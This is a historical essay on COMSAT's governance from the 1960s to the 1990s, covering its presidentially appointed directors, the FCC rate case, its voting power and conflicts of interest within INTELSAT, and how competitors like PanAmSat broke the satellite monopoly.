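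President Carter eventually appointed Joan Tobin, who had worked on his campaign, and Jesse Hill, an Atlanta insurance executive and old friend. President Reagan's first choices included Robert Garrick, who had worked in the White House, and Justin Dart, a friend. By 1984 the three presidential directors were Garrick, Neal Freeman and Pendleton James. Breslow called these later choices political appointments but did not think they had harmed the company. James, for example, knew a lot about personnel. The Act allowed such choices because it set no qualifications beyond citizenship. Breslow noted that it also did not define what presidential directors were supposed to do.

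The presidential directors' legal duties were clearer, and were owed to the company. In 1962 the Attorney General advised that they and the incorporators held private offices, even though the President appointed them and the Senate confirmed them. Schrader also found some sign in the congressional debates that they were meant to be fiduciaries of the corporation, who must put its interests before their own. COMSAT's articles of incorporation settled the matter by giving every director the same responsibilities to the company and its shareholders, regardless of how he was chosen.

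Melamed believed that this provision made the board a group of equals, in which the President's appointees had no special role. All the directors, he said, felt some responsibility to the nation as well as to the shareholders. He may have been right, but equal status also meant that the presidential directors had no more legal reason than the others to speak for the government. If the government wanted something that would cost COMSAT money, such as service to a poor country at a loss, their duty to the shareholders could give them reason to oppose it. They also had little help finding out what the government wanted. The Act's provisions on directors gave them no staff or instructions and did not require them to report to the President.

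### Did they change anything?

Melamed and Breslow handled the board's business for most of its first twenty years, but neither described a case in which the President's directors changed a decision. Neither mentioned any staff for these directors or any instructions from the White House. The directors may still have had influence. Breslow said that the board worked by consensus, and that management usually dealt with objections before a meeting or postponed the vote, so a director could have changed a proposal without the minutes showing it. He remembered very few occasions when anyone refused to support a decision. On one of them, John Johnson, a COMSAT executive, opposed a proposed venture with IBM.

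Westfall thought the whole board was "absolutely passive". He could not remember Meany ever making a comment at a meeting, and he credited Donner mainly with improving the wording of quarterly reports and perhaps the pension plan. He said the presidential directors had no basis for questioning the management because they were not experts in communications. He recalled the board standing up to Charyk only once, when it refused to let Charyk promote a financial executive.

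Breslow's view was kinder. He called Meany "a very effective director" because COMSAT was a highly political company and Meany understood politics. Breslow also learned so much from listening to Donner that he compared it to taking a business degree. Neither witness was neutral. Westfall represented a rival and had often fought the management, while Breslow still worked for the board when he gave his interviews. They also saw the board at different times. But Breslow was praising the directors' personal abilities, and he said that Donner's had nothing to do with how Donner got onto the board.

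Breslow did know of one director, on the board appointed by the President, who had used his position to change a decision. Before the share sale, the incorporators were about to choose a New York bank to handle transfers of COMSAT's stock. One of them, the head of the Chicago bank Continental Illinois, insisted that his own bank get the work. It won on a close vote, and Breslow said the result was a disaster for the company. Breslow arrived after the vote and learned of it from other directors and the written record. The sum at stake may have been small, but the story shows that presidential appointment and Senate confirmation did not keep private interests out of the board's decisions.

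Loevinger remembered suggesting presidentially appointed directors in 1962. He had meant them to represent the government's interest and moderate the interests of the owners. By 1985 he no longer trusted such arrangements, and he told the COMSAT History Project that it was an illusion to think one could "preserve a specific viewpoint or a particular interest through institutional arrangements". He said that nobody could predict whom a President would appoint, and that Presidents misjudged their own appointees. He compared the directors to judges, saying that conservatives and liberals had each at times looked to the courts for protection and been disappointed.

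COMSAT's experience supports him on the appointments, which went from national figures to political friends within fifteen years. But he also had a point in 1962, because the directors could have mattered in a deadlock between the carriers and the public, and the carriers knew this when they decided how hard to push. Westfall thought that a government-sponsored company needed well-known people on its board to keep political support. These benefits are real but much smaller than control. The three directors might also have done harm, since Levin reported fears that they would make the United States seem responsible for COMSAT's actions abroad and lead small investors to think the government had endorsed its shares.

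### Control from outside: the FCC and the rate case

Levin thought Congress had relied mainly on COMSAT's internal organisation to limit the company's power. In practice the FCC had much more effect. It intervened even before the share sale. In the summer of 1963 it criticised the incorporators for not yet having offered shares to the public. When it approved a $600,000 loan, it restricted $500,000 of it to research and design, and the company complained that the agency was doing the board's job.

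Leo Welch, COMSAT's first chairman, had been a senior executive at Standard Oil of New Jersey. Loevinger, who joined the FCC in 1963, recalled Welch protesting that he had never known such government interference in his business. Loevinger asked whether he had ever worked in a regulated business, and Welch admitted that he had not. Acheson spent much of his time trying to limit the FCC's reach. He feared that its interest in costs would spread "like a lava flow" to the company's staffing, salaries and contracts. Relations improved in the early 1970s, after both sides had made some concessions and new people had joined the FCC.

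The FCC's main power was over prices. COMSAT could charge enough to cover its expenses and earn a set percentage on its rate base, so it could justify higher prices with either a higher percentage or a larger rate base. COMSAT filed its first prices in May 1965. The FCC began an inquiry the next month but did not reach a decision until 1975.

COMSAT wanted a return of at least 15 per cent for its shareholders. The FCC allowed 11.3 per cent. It started with the 7.3 per cent that the government was then paying on its bonds and added 4 per cent for risk, the same as for AT&T. It then noticed that COMSAT had raised all its money from shares and none from borrowing, which was rare for a utility and expensive for customers, because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders. The FCC therefore calculated the return as if 45 per cent of the money were debt at 10.2 per cent interest:

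0.45 × 10.2% + 0.55 × 11.3% ≈ 10.8%

At the basic rate, COMSAT would earn $10.8 million a year on every $100 million of rate base, instead of the $15 million it wanted. It could earn up to 11.8 per cent if it made savings.

The FCC also rejected about half of the rate base that COMSAT claimed. It refused to count past profits that the company thought it should have made but had not. It left out another $25 million, most of it a reserve against failed launches, because COMSAT could have arranged to borrow in an emergency. At 10.8 per cent, that $25 million would have been worth about $2.7 million a year.

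COMSAT appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on 14 October 1977. Judge MacKinnon's opinion in *Communications Satellite Corp. v. F.C.C.* (1977) upheld the FCC on most of the large questions. The agency could choose its own method of calculating the rate base, exclude the reserve and past shortfalls, and set the return as if COMSAT had borrowed money. The court thought the FCC had underestimated the risk of depending on foreign governments, but accepted the agency's conclusion that COMSAT was no riskier overall than AT&T, partly because COMSAT had no debt.

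The court sent two points back to the FCC. The FCC had allowed COMSAT interest on money tied up in construction, but had based the rate on a mistaken forecast of the bond market. It had also ordered the company to remove its laboratories, worth more than $16 million, from the rate base within five years, because their research now benefited other businesses as well as the international service. MacKinnon held that the difficulty of dividing the cost did not justify excluding all of it, and that the FCC had to work out a fair division or find a better reason.

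The FCC had thus dealt with the problem that Westfall could not get the board to take up. It could not make COMSAT return its surplus capital, but it could reduce what customers paid for that capital. It had expert staff, the power to issue binding orders, and a duty to publish reasons that a court could review. The presidential directors had none of these. The agency was very slow, however, and its decision came ten years after COMSAT filed its first prices. FCC regulation also gave COMSAT a reason to seek profit elsewhere. Acheson said that he and, he believed, Charyk and McCormack wanted to expand into new businesses largely because the FCC would not regulate those businesses.

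## COMSAT as investor, manager and national representative in INTELSAT, 1964 to 1983

COMSAT needed foreign partners for a worldwide service, so in August 1964 the United States and its allies set up INTELSAT, an international organisation to own the satellites. Each member country named a signatory, the body that would invest and vote on its behalf. Most countries named a government telephone authority, but the United States named COMSAT. COMSAT, a company with private shareholders, was also INTELSAT's largest investor, and it managed the whole system while representing one of the members.

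### Negotiating with Europe

COMSAT first hoped to own all the satellites and lease channels to each foreign telephone authority under a separate agreement. For its cables, AT&T had long dealt with these authorities one at a time. COMSAT's plan failed, according to Shifflet's (1985) master's thesis, *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT*, because the Europeans set up a joint conference in December 1962 and would negotiate only as a group. The United States had the rockets and the satellites, but most of the traffic crossed the North Atlantic, so a system without Europe would not have been profitable.

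American officials knew that their technical lead would not last. In a position paper for a February 1964 meeting in Rome, published in the State Department's document collection *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they wrote that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years. They expected the Europeans to let COMSAT manage the system at first, but only in return for assurances about how INTELSAT would eventually work. The two sides settled on roughly this bargain, giving COMSAT control for a few years in return for a promise of new negotiations.

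The State Department could only advise COMSAT on these talks, and the company sometimes acted on its own. Abram Chayes, in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, described one such case in March 1964. At Rome the Americans had accepted a European plan to start negotiating in March or April. COMSAT then decided it disliked the plan, and the department declined to set a date, which irritated the Europeans. Chayes worried that if the department pushed COMSAT to negotiate, it would be blamed for the result, and Congress would again object to the department's involvement. The Europeans did not change their minds, and a week later Chayes told them that an American delegation would arrive on 6 April. COMSAT had delayed the government by a few weeks.

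COMSAT was also discussing a deal with the Defense Department, under which the armed forces would have used about half the capacity of a shared system. Sweden and Austria said they could not join such a system, and a British diplomat reported that the Europeans considered it a "political non-starter". Representative Chet Holifield, whose subcommittee was studying military satellites, doubted that the government should entrust its most sensitive messages to a corporation "which must pay dividends to stockholders". The armed forces eventually built their own satellites.

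The Soviet Union stayed out of INTELSAT. When American and Soviet officials met in Geneva in June 1964, the Soviets objected to basing control on telephone traffic, which gave the United States a majority. They also feared that the founders could impose harsh terms on countries that joined later. According to the State Department's record, Chayes replied that American law would not allow this, and stressed the President's authority over COMSAT.

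### The interim agreements

The United States opened two linked agreements for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. Governments signed one, and the bodies that would pay for the satellites signed the other. The full text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists nineteen founding countries. The agreements took effect immediately for eleven of them, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

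The signatories owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to their investment shares, which were their percentages of INTELSAT's capital. These shares also determined how many votes each signatory had. In 1964 the negotiators set the shares using forecasts of 1968 telephone traffic, which they based on existing cable traffic. Countries with few cables therefore got small shares. The agreements put the cost of the first satellites at $200 million. COMSAT had to pay 61 per cent, or $122 million, and had just raised $200 million from its shareholders.

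As manager, COMSAT recommended the type of satellite, prepared the budgets, chose the contractors and signed contracts in its own name. The other members reimbursed their share of its costs and paid it a fee. COMSAT answered to the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, where the signatories voted. It had to consult the committee before seeking bids for any contract likely to exceed $500,000, and get its approval before signing one. The committee also approved launches, and its members could inspect COMSAT's accounts.

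INTELSAT was not yet a legal body separate from its members. COMSAT therefore signed the standard agreements for satellite capacity on INTELSAT's behalf, according to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). A foreign telephone authority had to contract with COMSAT to use satellites it partly owned.

### How the votes worked

New members could take no more than 17 per cent of INTELSAT between them, and the founders gave up shares in proportion to make room. Every founder would therefore keep at least 83 per cent of its original share. For COMSAT this meant:

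61.0% × 0.83 ≈ 50.6%

| Signatories | Share in 1964 (%) | Share if new members took the full 17% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COMSAT | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0.0 | 17.0 |

The annex to the agreements gives COMSAT's first share as 61.0 per cent. Some accounts give 60.1, probably because somebody swapped two digits. They include Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes INTELSAT as a template for an international AI project. It also gives 50.5 per cent as the minimum to which the American share could fall. That is inconsistent with a first share of 60.1, because 83 per cent of 60.1 is only 49.9, which would have left COMSAT without a majority.

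The committee decided routine questions by a simple majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could win them alone. It could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 votes. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts and COMSAT's fee as manager. For these, the members in favour had to have at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member:

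61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5

COMSAT could veto any of these decisions, because all the other members together had only 39 votes. But it needed 12.5 of those votes to pass one. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5, so the European members could block a proposal if they all opposed it. Britain, France and Germany could not do so by themselves, because COMSAT could still get 18.4 votes from the remaining members.

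The number of extra votes COMSAT needed fell to 8.5 if the committee failed to agree within 60 days on the satellites for the first global service, or on the budgets, contracts and launches for the early stages. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on bringing these three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. The 60-day rule did not cover COMSAT's fee or the charges for using the satellites, so Europe kept more power over what COMSAT could earn from them.

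The European members lost their combined veto as INTELSAT grew. Dilution reduced every founder's share by the same proportion, but COMSAT kept its veto. Once new members had their full 17 votes, they could supply the 12.5 that COMSAT needed to pass a proposal, and even a united Europe could not stop it unless some new members sided with Europe.

The committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This may show that COMSAT looked for agreement, but members also had little reason to vote against a company that could outvote them. Shifflet quotes a committee member who said contesting COMSAT's position would be "pointless agitation".

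### The first satellites and who built them

INTELSAT's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, less than eight months after the agreements were signed. COMSAT had ordered it before the agreements existed. The members had hoped for basic global coverage by late 1967 and achieved it in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Capacity grew from 240 circuits on Early Bird to 4,000 on the INTELSAT IV satellites, and by 1971 INTELSAT had 82 members. Despite the delay, it grew quickly for an organisation that needed the consent of so many governments.

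The members argued most about who should build the satellites. The Europeans wanted INTELSAT to award contracts in proportion to investment. The United States wanted the best equipment at the best price, which favoured American companies. The 1964 agreements made price and quality the main test. If bids were equally good, COMSAT and the committee were to spread the work roughly in line with investment shares. This did little for Europe while American companies were so far ahead.

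COMSAT had bought Early Bird entirely from American companies. Foreign companies received 2.3 per cent of the contracts for the INTELSAT II satellites and 4.6 per cent for INTELSAT III. In 1967 Eurospace, an association of European aerospace companies, complained that Europe supplied 28 per cent of INTELSAT's capital and received less than 4 per cent of its spending.

The foreign share rose to 36 per cent for the first four INTELSAT IV satellites. COMSAT then complained of delays and technical faults, and the foreign share of the next group fell below 10 per cent. This gives some support to COMSAT's argument that sharing out the work had drawbacks. However, COMSAT both chose the contractors and judged their work.

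The Europeans had also joined hoping to learn how to build satellites. They were entitled to use inventions from INTELSAT's contracts without paying royalties, but the State Department restricted exports of satellite technology because it resembled missile technology. Several members suspected that the Americans were using military secrecy to protect their monopoly. Shifflet points out that COMSAT was not wholly to blame, since the government controlled exports.

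### COMSAT's conflicts of interest

As manager, COMSAT was supposed to serve every member, but as the largest owner it voted on its own recommendations. It also knew much more about satellites than the other signatories, so they found it hard to question its choice of design or contractor. By 1969 almost every member outside the United States wanted an international body to take over management. The American delegation replied that an international staff could not do the technical work as efficiently or cheaply as COMSAT.

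The delegation's head, Leonard Marks, also said that the United States had never used its veto and never would. A European spokesman asked why Marks then wanted to keep the veto in the agreements. The question was fair, since simply having a veto often lets a member get its way.

COMSAT's duty to represent the United States could also conflict with its wish to make a profit. In the negotiations of 1969, the State Department cared most about keeping the allies in INTELSAT and was willing to make concessions. COMSAT wanted to remain manager, and it could wait because the interim agreements stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The members aimed to have the new agreements in force by 1 January 1970, but they did not take effect until February 1973. Some observers suspected COMSAT of stalling. COMSAT did benefit from the delay, but Shifflet does not show that it caused it, and the 98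 countries had many other things to disagree about.

A further conflict arose because COMSAT sold INTELSAT's service in the United States but could also make money by building other systems. By 1967 it was planning a satellite system for domestic American traffic, while the United States was telling the Europeans that a single global system was best for everyone and discouraging them from building a regional one. COMSAT argued that European countries were too small to need satellites for calls within their borders, whereas the United States stretched to Alaska and Hawaii. The Europeans replied that COMSAT should compare the United States with Europe as a whole. COMSAT's argument was sound for France or Germany alone, but the Europeans were proposing a system to serve most of Europe and North Africa.

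### The definitive agreements

The first conference on permanent arrangements opened in February 1969 and ended a month later with little more than a decision to meet again. A second conference, in 1970, was close to failing when Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The United States accepted it quickly because it feared the Europeans might leave. In May 1971 the members approved the final text by 73 votes to none.

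The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) made INTELSAT a legal body that owned its satellites and could sign its own contracts. Each signatory's investment share now depended on its actual use of the system. Every government had one vote in an Assembly that considered broad policy, and every signatory had one vote at a yearly meeting. A Board of Governors with about twenty members ran the system, and votes on the Board still depended mainly on use.

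No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the board's votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. The board could approve an important decision in two ways:

- at least four governors, with two-thirds of the votes between them, supported it; or
- all the governors except three supported it, however many votes they had.

With 40 per cent of the vote, COMSAT needed another 26.7 per cent from at least three other governors to reach two-thirds, more than twice the 12.5 per cent it had needed before. The other governors had only 60 per cent, so they could not reach two-thirds without it. But on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could overrule COMSAT and two allies, so it needed three allies to be sure of stopping a proposal. COMSAT was still by far the strongest member, but it could no longer control INTELSAT alone.

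COMSAT also lost its role as manager, but in stages. It stayed on as a contractor for six years, until February 1979. At first INTELSAT had a Secretary General, who could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise the company. A Director General was to take over by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of its contract. The gradual handover gave INTELSAT time to build its own staff before it lost COMSAT's. Even after 1979 the Director General had to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so COMSAT could still compete for some of it.

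INTELSAT also stopped using investment shares to decide between equal bids. It now had to invite bids from all countries, and if two were equally good it would choose the one that did more for worldwide competition.

### How the government instructed COMSAT

Federal agencies told COMSAT how to vote in INTELSAT. President Johnson delegated his duties under the 1962 Act, including supervising COMSAT's dealings abroad, in a January 1965 executive order, which President Nixon amended in September 1970, according to the legal reference site CustomsMobile.

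According to the IT Law Wiki, the order had the State Department supervise COMSAT's foreign relations and the White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy coordinate the agencies. The FCC kept its own powers under the Act. The agencies developed an "instructional process" for COMSAT's actions in INTELSAT but kept disagreeing about who had the final say. By the 1990s, according to GAO, the State Department, the Commerce Department and the FCC shared oversight of COMSAT.

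The government could instruct COMSAT on how to vote on a single proposal. In a memorandum in the National Archives, written while the interim committee still ran INTELSAT, an official recommended that COMSAT "be instructed to vote against" a proposal for a European regional system so that the government would have time to study how the plan would affect INTELSAT's other members. The power to instruct COMSAT gave the government more influence than its three seats on the company's board, because an instruction applied to all of COMSAT's votes in INTELSAT. But it worked only if the agencies heard about a question in time and agreed on an answer.

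A government instruction might also cost COMSAT money, and its directors had a duty to its shareholders. Congress later dealt with part of this problem through a provision in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, which says COMSAT is not liable for carrying out a specific written government instruction in its foreign dealings.

### COMSAT General

The FCC tried to separate COMSAT's INTELSAT business from its other ventures. In 1972 it decided that COMSAT could offer domestic satellite service only through a separate subsidiary, according to the text of the decision published by JAXA, Japan's space agency. COMSAT set up COMSAT General for this purpose. In 1973 the FCC rejected COMSAT's first plan for financing the subsidiary because COMSAT would have carried all the risk and might have been unable to meet its obligations to INTELSAT.

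The FCC accepted a revised plan in January 1974. COMSAT would invest $250 million over three or four years but would not guarantee any of COMSAT General's debts, which limited how much COMSAT could lose. The two companies had to have different officers and deal with each other as unrelated companies would. But the FCC allowed them to share directors, and everyone on COMSAT General's board was a director or officer of COMSAT, so the same people still decided what both companies would do.

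COMSAT General soon expanded beyond domestic satellites. It owned most of MARISAT, which served the US Navy and commercial ships from 1976, and joined IBM and the insurance company Aetna in a business network called Satellite Business Systems. It also bought into companies that owned ground stations in Panama and Nicaragua. In 1979 COMSAT bought a company that monitored pollution and other environmental conditions.

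Shifflet suggests that COMSAT turned to these businesses because it had lost its majority in INTELSAT and its job as manager. This probably explains some of the expansion after 1973, but it cannot explain all of it. COMSAT was already planning a domestic system by 1967, when it still had both, and Acheson recalled that its managers also wanted to escape FCC regulation.

### The FCC's study and the proposal to split the company

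In 1978 Congress made COMSAT the American member of INMARSAT, a new international organisation for ships' communications, and told the FCC to study whether the company could do both jobs properly. The FCC published an interim report in 1979 and its full study in 1980. The commission did not want to keep COMSAT out of other businesses, since customers might benefit from its expertise. But it thought COMSAT had an unfair advantage over competitors, because that expertise came from its monopoly and from taxpayer-funded technology.

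The FCC also worried about COMSAT's divided loyalties. COMSAT was earning about $20 million over five years by advising ARABSAT, a planned satellite system for 21 Arab countries. ARABSAT's members had to consult INTELSAT about whether the new system would cause INTELSAT serious economic harm. INTELSAT's Board of Governors would advise on this, and COMSAT had the most votes on the Board, so it would help judge a project that it was being paid to advise.

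COMSAT had already faced a choice between INTELSAT and its own subsidiary, COMSAT General, in 1978. INTELSAT was considering putting equipment for ships' communications on three of its satellites, and COMSAT had asked the FCC for permission to take part. COMSAT General wanted to buy similar equipment on five Hughes satellites. COMSAT supported its subsidiary and asked to withdraw its INTELSAT application, saying that the subsidiary's plan was better and that doing both would be too expensive.

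The government told COMSAT to keep both plans open. INTELSAT then went ahead with its own plan, with COMSAT's support, and COMSAT General withdrew. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency complained that COMSAT had made its original decision without consulting the government. COMSAT replied that the outcome proved the existing safeguards worked. They worked in this case, but only because COMSAT needed the FCC's permission and so could not keep its change of mind private. The FCC concluded that COMSAT's directors would naturally consider profits, and that the company should not act on such questions before the government had considered them.

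COMSAT's INTELSAT prices depended on its costs, so it had a reason to charge its INTELSAT business for work that helped its unregulated businesses. In 1979 COMSAT assigned 32 per cent of its laboratories' costs to a research programme that its American INTELSAT customers paid for. The FCC found that COMSAT was using some of the results in its competitive businesses. COMSAT said that its accounting system divided costs fairly, but the FCC doubted that any accounting system could separate such similar activities.

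The FCC therefore proposed to divide COMSAT in two. COMSAT Global would handle INTELSAT and INMARSAT, and COMSAT National would take everything else, including the laboratories. The two would have separate officers, buildings, accounts and marketing. COMSAT reorganised its subsidiaries but kept the laboratories in the parent company, arguing that moving them would be inefficient and would make it harder for INTELSAT's foreign members to use them. In August 1982 the FCC repeated its support for separation.

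Congress then took up the argument. A House bill of 1983, H.R. 4464, would have made COMSAT give up all its businesses outside INTELSAT. A milder bill, H.R. 5724, would have let it keep them in a subsidiary with its own directors, staff and accounts. A House subcommittee began hearings on both in June 1984. Either bill would have stopped COMSAT's own directors and officers from also running its competitive businesses, an arrangement the FCC had allowed ten years earlier.

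## How competitors broke the satellite monopoly, 1970 to 1997

By 1984, when a House subcommittee began hearings on splitting COMSAT, other American companies had domestic satellites in orbit, and several had asked to compete with INTELSAT abroad. Domestic competition was easier to allow because the INTELSAT agreement required a country to consult the organisation about technical interference from a domestic system, but not about business INTELSAT might lose.

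### Open skies

The FCC opened an inquiry into domestic satellites in March 1966, but it still had no policy when Richard Nixon became President in January 1969. Nixon's White House came to believe that any company with enough money and technical skill should be free to launch a domestic system, a policy known as "open skies". On 18 December 1969, the White House aide Clay Whitehead asked the Attorney General to check a draft of the policy for legal problems (Whitehead 1969, *Telecommunications (Domestic Satellite) October December 1969*), and the White House released it early in 1970.

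The same White House file contains the reasoning of an Economic Committee that worked on the policy. The committee estimated that the satellites for a television network might cost $80 million. It expected larger systems to cost somewhat less per unit of capacity, but not by enough to prevent workable competition. The case for a monopoly in 1962 had relied on the high cost and spare capacity of a global system, and the committee saw no such obstacle to competition among domestic systems. Under one option, which it called "competitive entry", the FCC would check whether an applicant could afford to build its system, but not whether the system would make money or take business from others.

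The White House could only advise the FCC, which invited applications in March 1970. It received eight proposals for complete systems, according to the FCC's *Establishment of Domestic Communications-Satellite Facilities by Non-Governmental Entities* (1972). In June 1972 the commission decided to admit every qualified applicant, although its chairman and two other members dissented.

### Why the FCC refused to choose one system

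The FCC did not know what domestic satellites would be good for. AT&T saw no saving in sending ordinary domestic calls by satellite, and nobody knew whether callers would put up with the delay. The television networks had not decided whether to use satellites. Most of the other applicants were counting on customers they did not yet have. The commission thought that only working systems could settle these questions, and that several companies trying different things would learn more than one company would.

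The FCC could have chosen a single system only by merging the applicants or comparing them in hearings, and either way it would have had to judge a market that did not exist. Its staff wanted to push the applicants into groups, but the commission let them decide whether to join forces. It also relaxed its usual requirement that newcomers prove the market could support them, because most would not have met it. The newcomers would be risking their own money, and existing services would continue if they failed.

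The FCC still set conditions for entry. Applicants had to show that they had the money and skill to build a system, and that the public would benefit enough to justify the orbital positions and frequencies they would use. Carriers serving Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico also had to propose bringing their prices into line with those on the mainland. The FCC could therefore admit competitors and still require affordable service to remote places as a condition of the licence.

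AT&T was the hardest applicant for the FCC to deal with. A satellite costs about as much to run nearly empty as full, so the cost per circuit falls as the owner brings more traffic. AT&T could fill a satellite with telephone calls on the first day and then sell television and data links more cheaply than any newcomer could. It might also make its telephone customers subsidize those links, and the FCC doubted its own ability to detect this. The commission therefore limited AT&T at first mainly to ordinary telephone service and a military telephone network. AT&T could ask to offer more services after three years of operation, or sooner if its competitors had filled much of their capacity.

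Critics on the left thought the policy favored big business. Radical Software's *Domestic Communications Satellites* complained that the policy called for almost no regulation of systems that the country's largest communications and aerospace firms would own. The applicants did include large firms such as AT&T, RCA and Hughes. But the policy strictly limited AT&T, the largest of them, which would probably have kept most of the market otherwise.

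### COMSAT's choice

COMSAT had filed two applications, one to provide satellites to AT&T under a contract and one for its own system to serve other customers. The FCC rejected the contract and made COMSAT choose between two kinds of business.

- It could serve AT&T, but only as a wholesaler. It would have to lease capacity to every carrier on the same terms, let carriers use their own ground stations, and limit how much of the system any one carrier could take.
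- It could give up AT&T's business, and then sell directly to the public as well as to other carriers.

The FCC did not expect COMSAT to compete hard against AT&T, which would be one of its main sources of revenue. AT&T's guaranteed payments would also have given COMSAT a large head start over the other newcomers. AT&T still owned 29 per cent of COMSAT's shares, but its decision to sell them removed that objection. COMSAT ended up in both businesses, leasing satellites to AT&T through its subsidiary COMSAT General and selling directly to companies through Satellite Business Systems, which it partly owned.

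### The test of "significant economic harm"

Anyone who wanted to compete abroad had to consult INTELSAT, which stood to lose business. The 1971 agreement allowed a "separate system", an international satellite system with another owner, but its backers had to show INTELSAT that it would cause neither technical interference nor "significant economic harm". This requirement was nearly the opposite of the Economic Committee's "competitive entry", which disregarded harm to existing companies.

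The agreement did not define the phrase. The FCC looked into the phrase's history for a 1985 order, which JAXA has published, and found only that "significant" was a compromise between "substantial" and "any". INTELSAT decided each case separately. A country had to describe the traffic its system would carry, and INTELSAT estimated how its own costs and charges would change if it lost that traffic. By 1985 it had approved several regional systems, including ARABSAT and a European one, largely because they would take little traffic from it. None of these cases showed how INTELSAT would respond to a private company that wanted to serve its busiest routes.

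The FCC worked out a test of its own, based on the return that INTELSAT could expect on its capital in the long run.

| INTELSAT's expected return | The FCC's verdict |
|---|---|
| At least what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk | No economic harm |
| Less than that, but at least the return on a risk-free investment | Harm, but not significant |
| Less than the return on a risk-free investment | Harm that may be significant |

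Suppose that government bonds paid 10 per cent and investments as risky as INTELSAT paid 14 per cent. Under the FCC's test, competitors could reduce INTELSAT's return from 14 per cent to 10 without doing it significant harm, which was generous to newcomers. The test's weakness was that INTELSAT, which set its charges to cover its costs plus a return, could protect that return by charging more to customers who had no alternative. Those customers would be worse off, but the test would show no significant harm to INTELSAT. The test also did not bind INTELSAT, whose members would make up their own minds.

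### Orion, PanAmSat and President Reagan

Orion Satellite Corporation applied to the FCC on 11 March 1983 to build a system across the North Atlantic. Four more companies followed by the end of May 1984, according to the order published by JAXA. The last was Reynold Anselmo's company, Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat). COMSAT held 24 per cent of the votes on the INTELSAT board that would examine their plans.

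The Reagan administration asked the FCC to hold the applications while it decided what to do, according to *The New Cable-TV Act*, a legal article of the time. Orion asked for a White House meeting about its plan. The President's counsel supplied a draft reply turning the company down (Fielding, 1983, *Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting*).

On 28 November 1984 President Reagan used the 1962 Act's national-interest clause for the first time to let separate satellite systems compete with INTELSAT, declaring them "required in the national interest" (Reagan, 1984, *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*). He left the details to the Secretaries of State and Commerce, who wrote to the FCC the same day with two conditions. Separate systems could sell or lease capacity only for traffic that did not connect to the public telephone and message networks. At least one foreign authority also had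 to approve each system and join the United States in consulting INTELSAT.

Congress wrote these conditions into law in August 1985. It also required the State Department to instruct COMSAT to obtain records from INTELSAT showing that INTELSAT's prices on the affected routes reflected its costs (U.S. Code, 2011). The government was thus using its power over COMSAT to stop INTELSAT from undercutting COMSAT's new competitors.

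### The bar on the telephone network

The FCC approved separate systems in July 1985 but barred them from connecting to public networks. The ban covered ordinary telephone calls, telex, telegrams, fax and switched data, whichever carrier provided them. Telephone calls alone were forecast to make up 90 per cent of the voice circuits to the eighteen countries concerned in 1988, so the ban kept most of the market for INTELSAT. Separate systems could carry television and private lines, such as a link between two offices of the same company.

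The order published by JAXA describes the FCC's strict rules for keeping private-line traffic off the public network. A company with a private line from New York to London could not pass a call from that line into the public network through its switchboard, even if an operator connected it by hand. It also could not send data to a computer that stored the data and later forwarded them over the public network. Companies had to set up their switchboards to block such connections, and a company official had to swear that they had done so. Satellite operators had to write the ban into every lease, and foreign authorities had to agree to enforce it. The administration admitted that no such rules could be "air-tight".

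An FCC official later told GAO that the ban had been necessary to get INTELSAT's approval, because INTELSAT was opposing competition. After consultations, INTELSAT's members cleared PanAmSat to serve Britain, Germany, Ireland and several countries in Central and South America. PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988.

### How the restrictions ended

By 1996 the government had removed most of the rules that protected COMSAT and INTELSAT. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) traces the history of several of these rules.

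| Rule | Introduced | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| COMSAT owns half of the American ground stations that serve INTELSAT | 1966 | 1984 |
| AT&T divides its transatlantic traffic about equally between cables and satellites | 1971 | 1988 |
| Separate systems stay off the public networks | 1985 | Relaxed in stages, with 1 January 1997 set for full removal |

The bar on connecting separate satellite systems to the telephone network ended in stages because the United States waited for INTELSAT to agree to each one. Each time, INTELSAT found that separate systems could carry somewhat more traffic without significantly harming it, the administration revised its conditions, and the FCC loosened its rules. In 1992 INTELSAT decided that separate systems could offer anything except basic telephone service. A State Department official told GAO that INTELSAT made these decisions under American pressure.

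By 1996, according to COMSAT, INTELSAT was close to dropping its review of economic harm. The technical review remained, and a dispute that year suggested that INTELSAT could also use it to protect itself from economic harm. Columbia Communications, an American company, was leasing capacity on a NASA satellite whose orbital position INTELSAT planned to take over. When Columbia asked to stay longer, INTELSAT found that the NASA satellite and its own would interfere with each other. The FCC concluded that INTELSAT's real reason was that the position was too valuable commercially to share, and let Columbia stay for the time being. COMSAT denied that INTELSAT had a commercial motive.

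### PanAmSat's lawsuit

PanAmSat sued COMSAT under the antitrust laws in 1989. The Second Circuit summarized PanAmSat's claims in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (1991). PanAmSat accused COMSAT and the other signatories of passing a resolution to boycott separate systems, delaying consultations, setting prices without regard to cost, and buying more satellite capacity than they needed. It also said COMSAT had refused to do business with it and had told customers that PanAmSat would not have enough capacity or finish its consultations in time.

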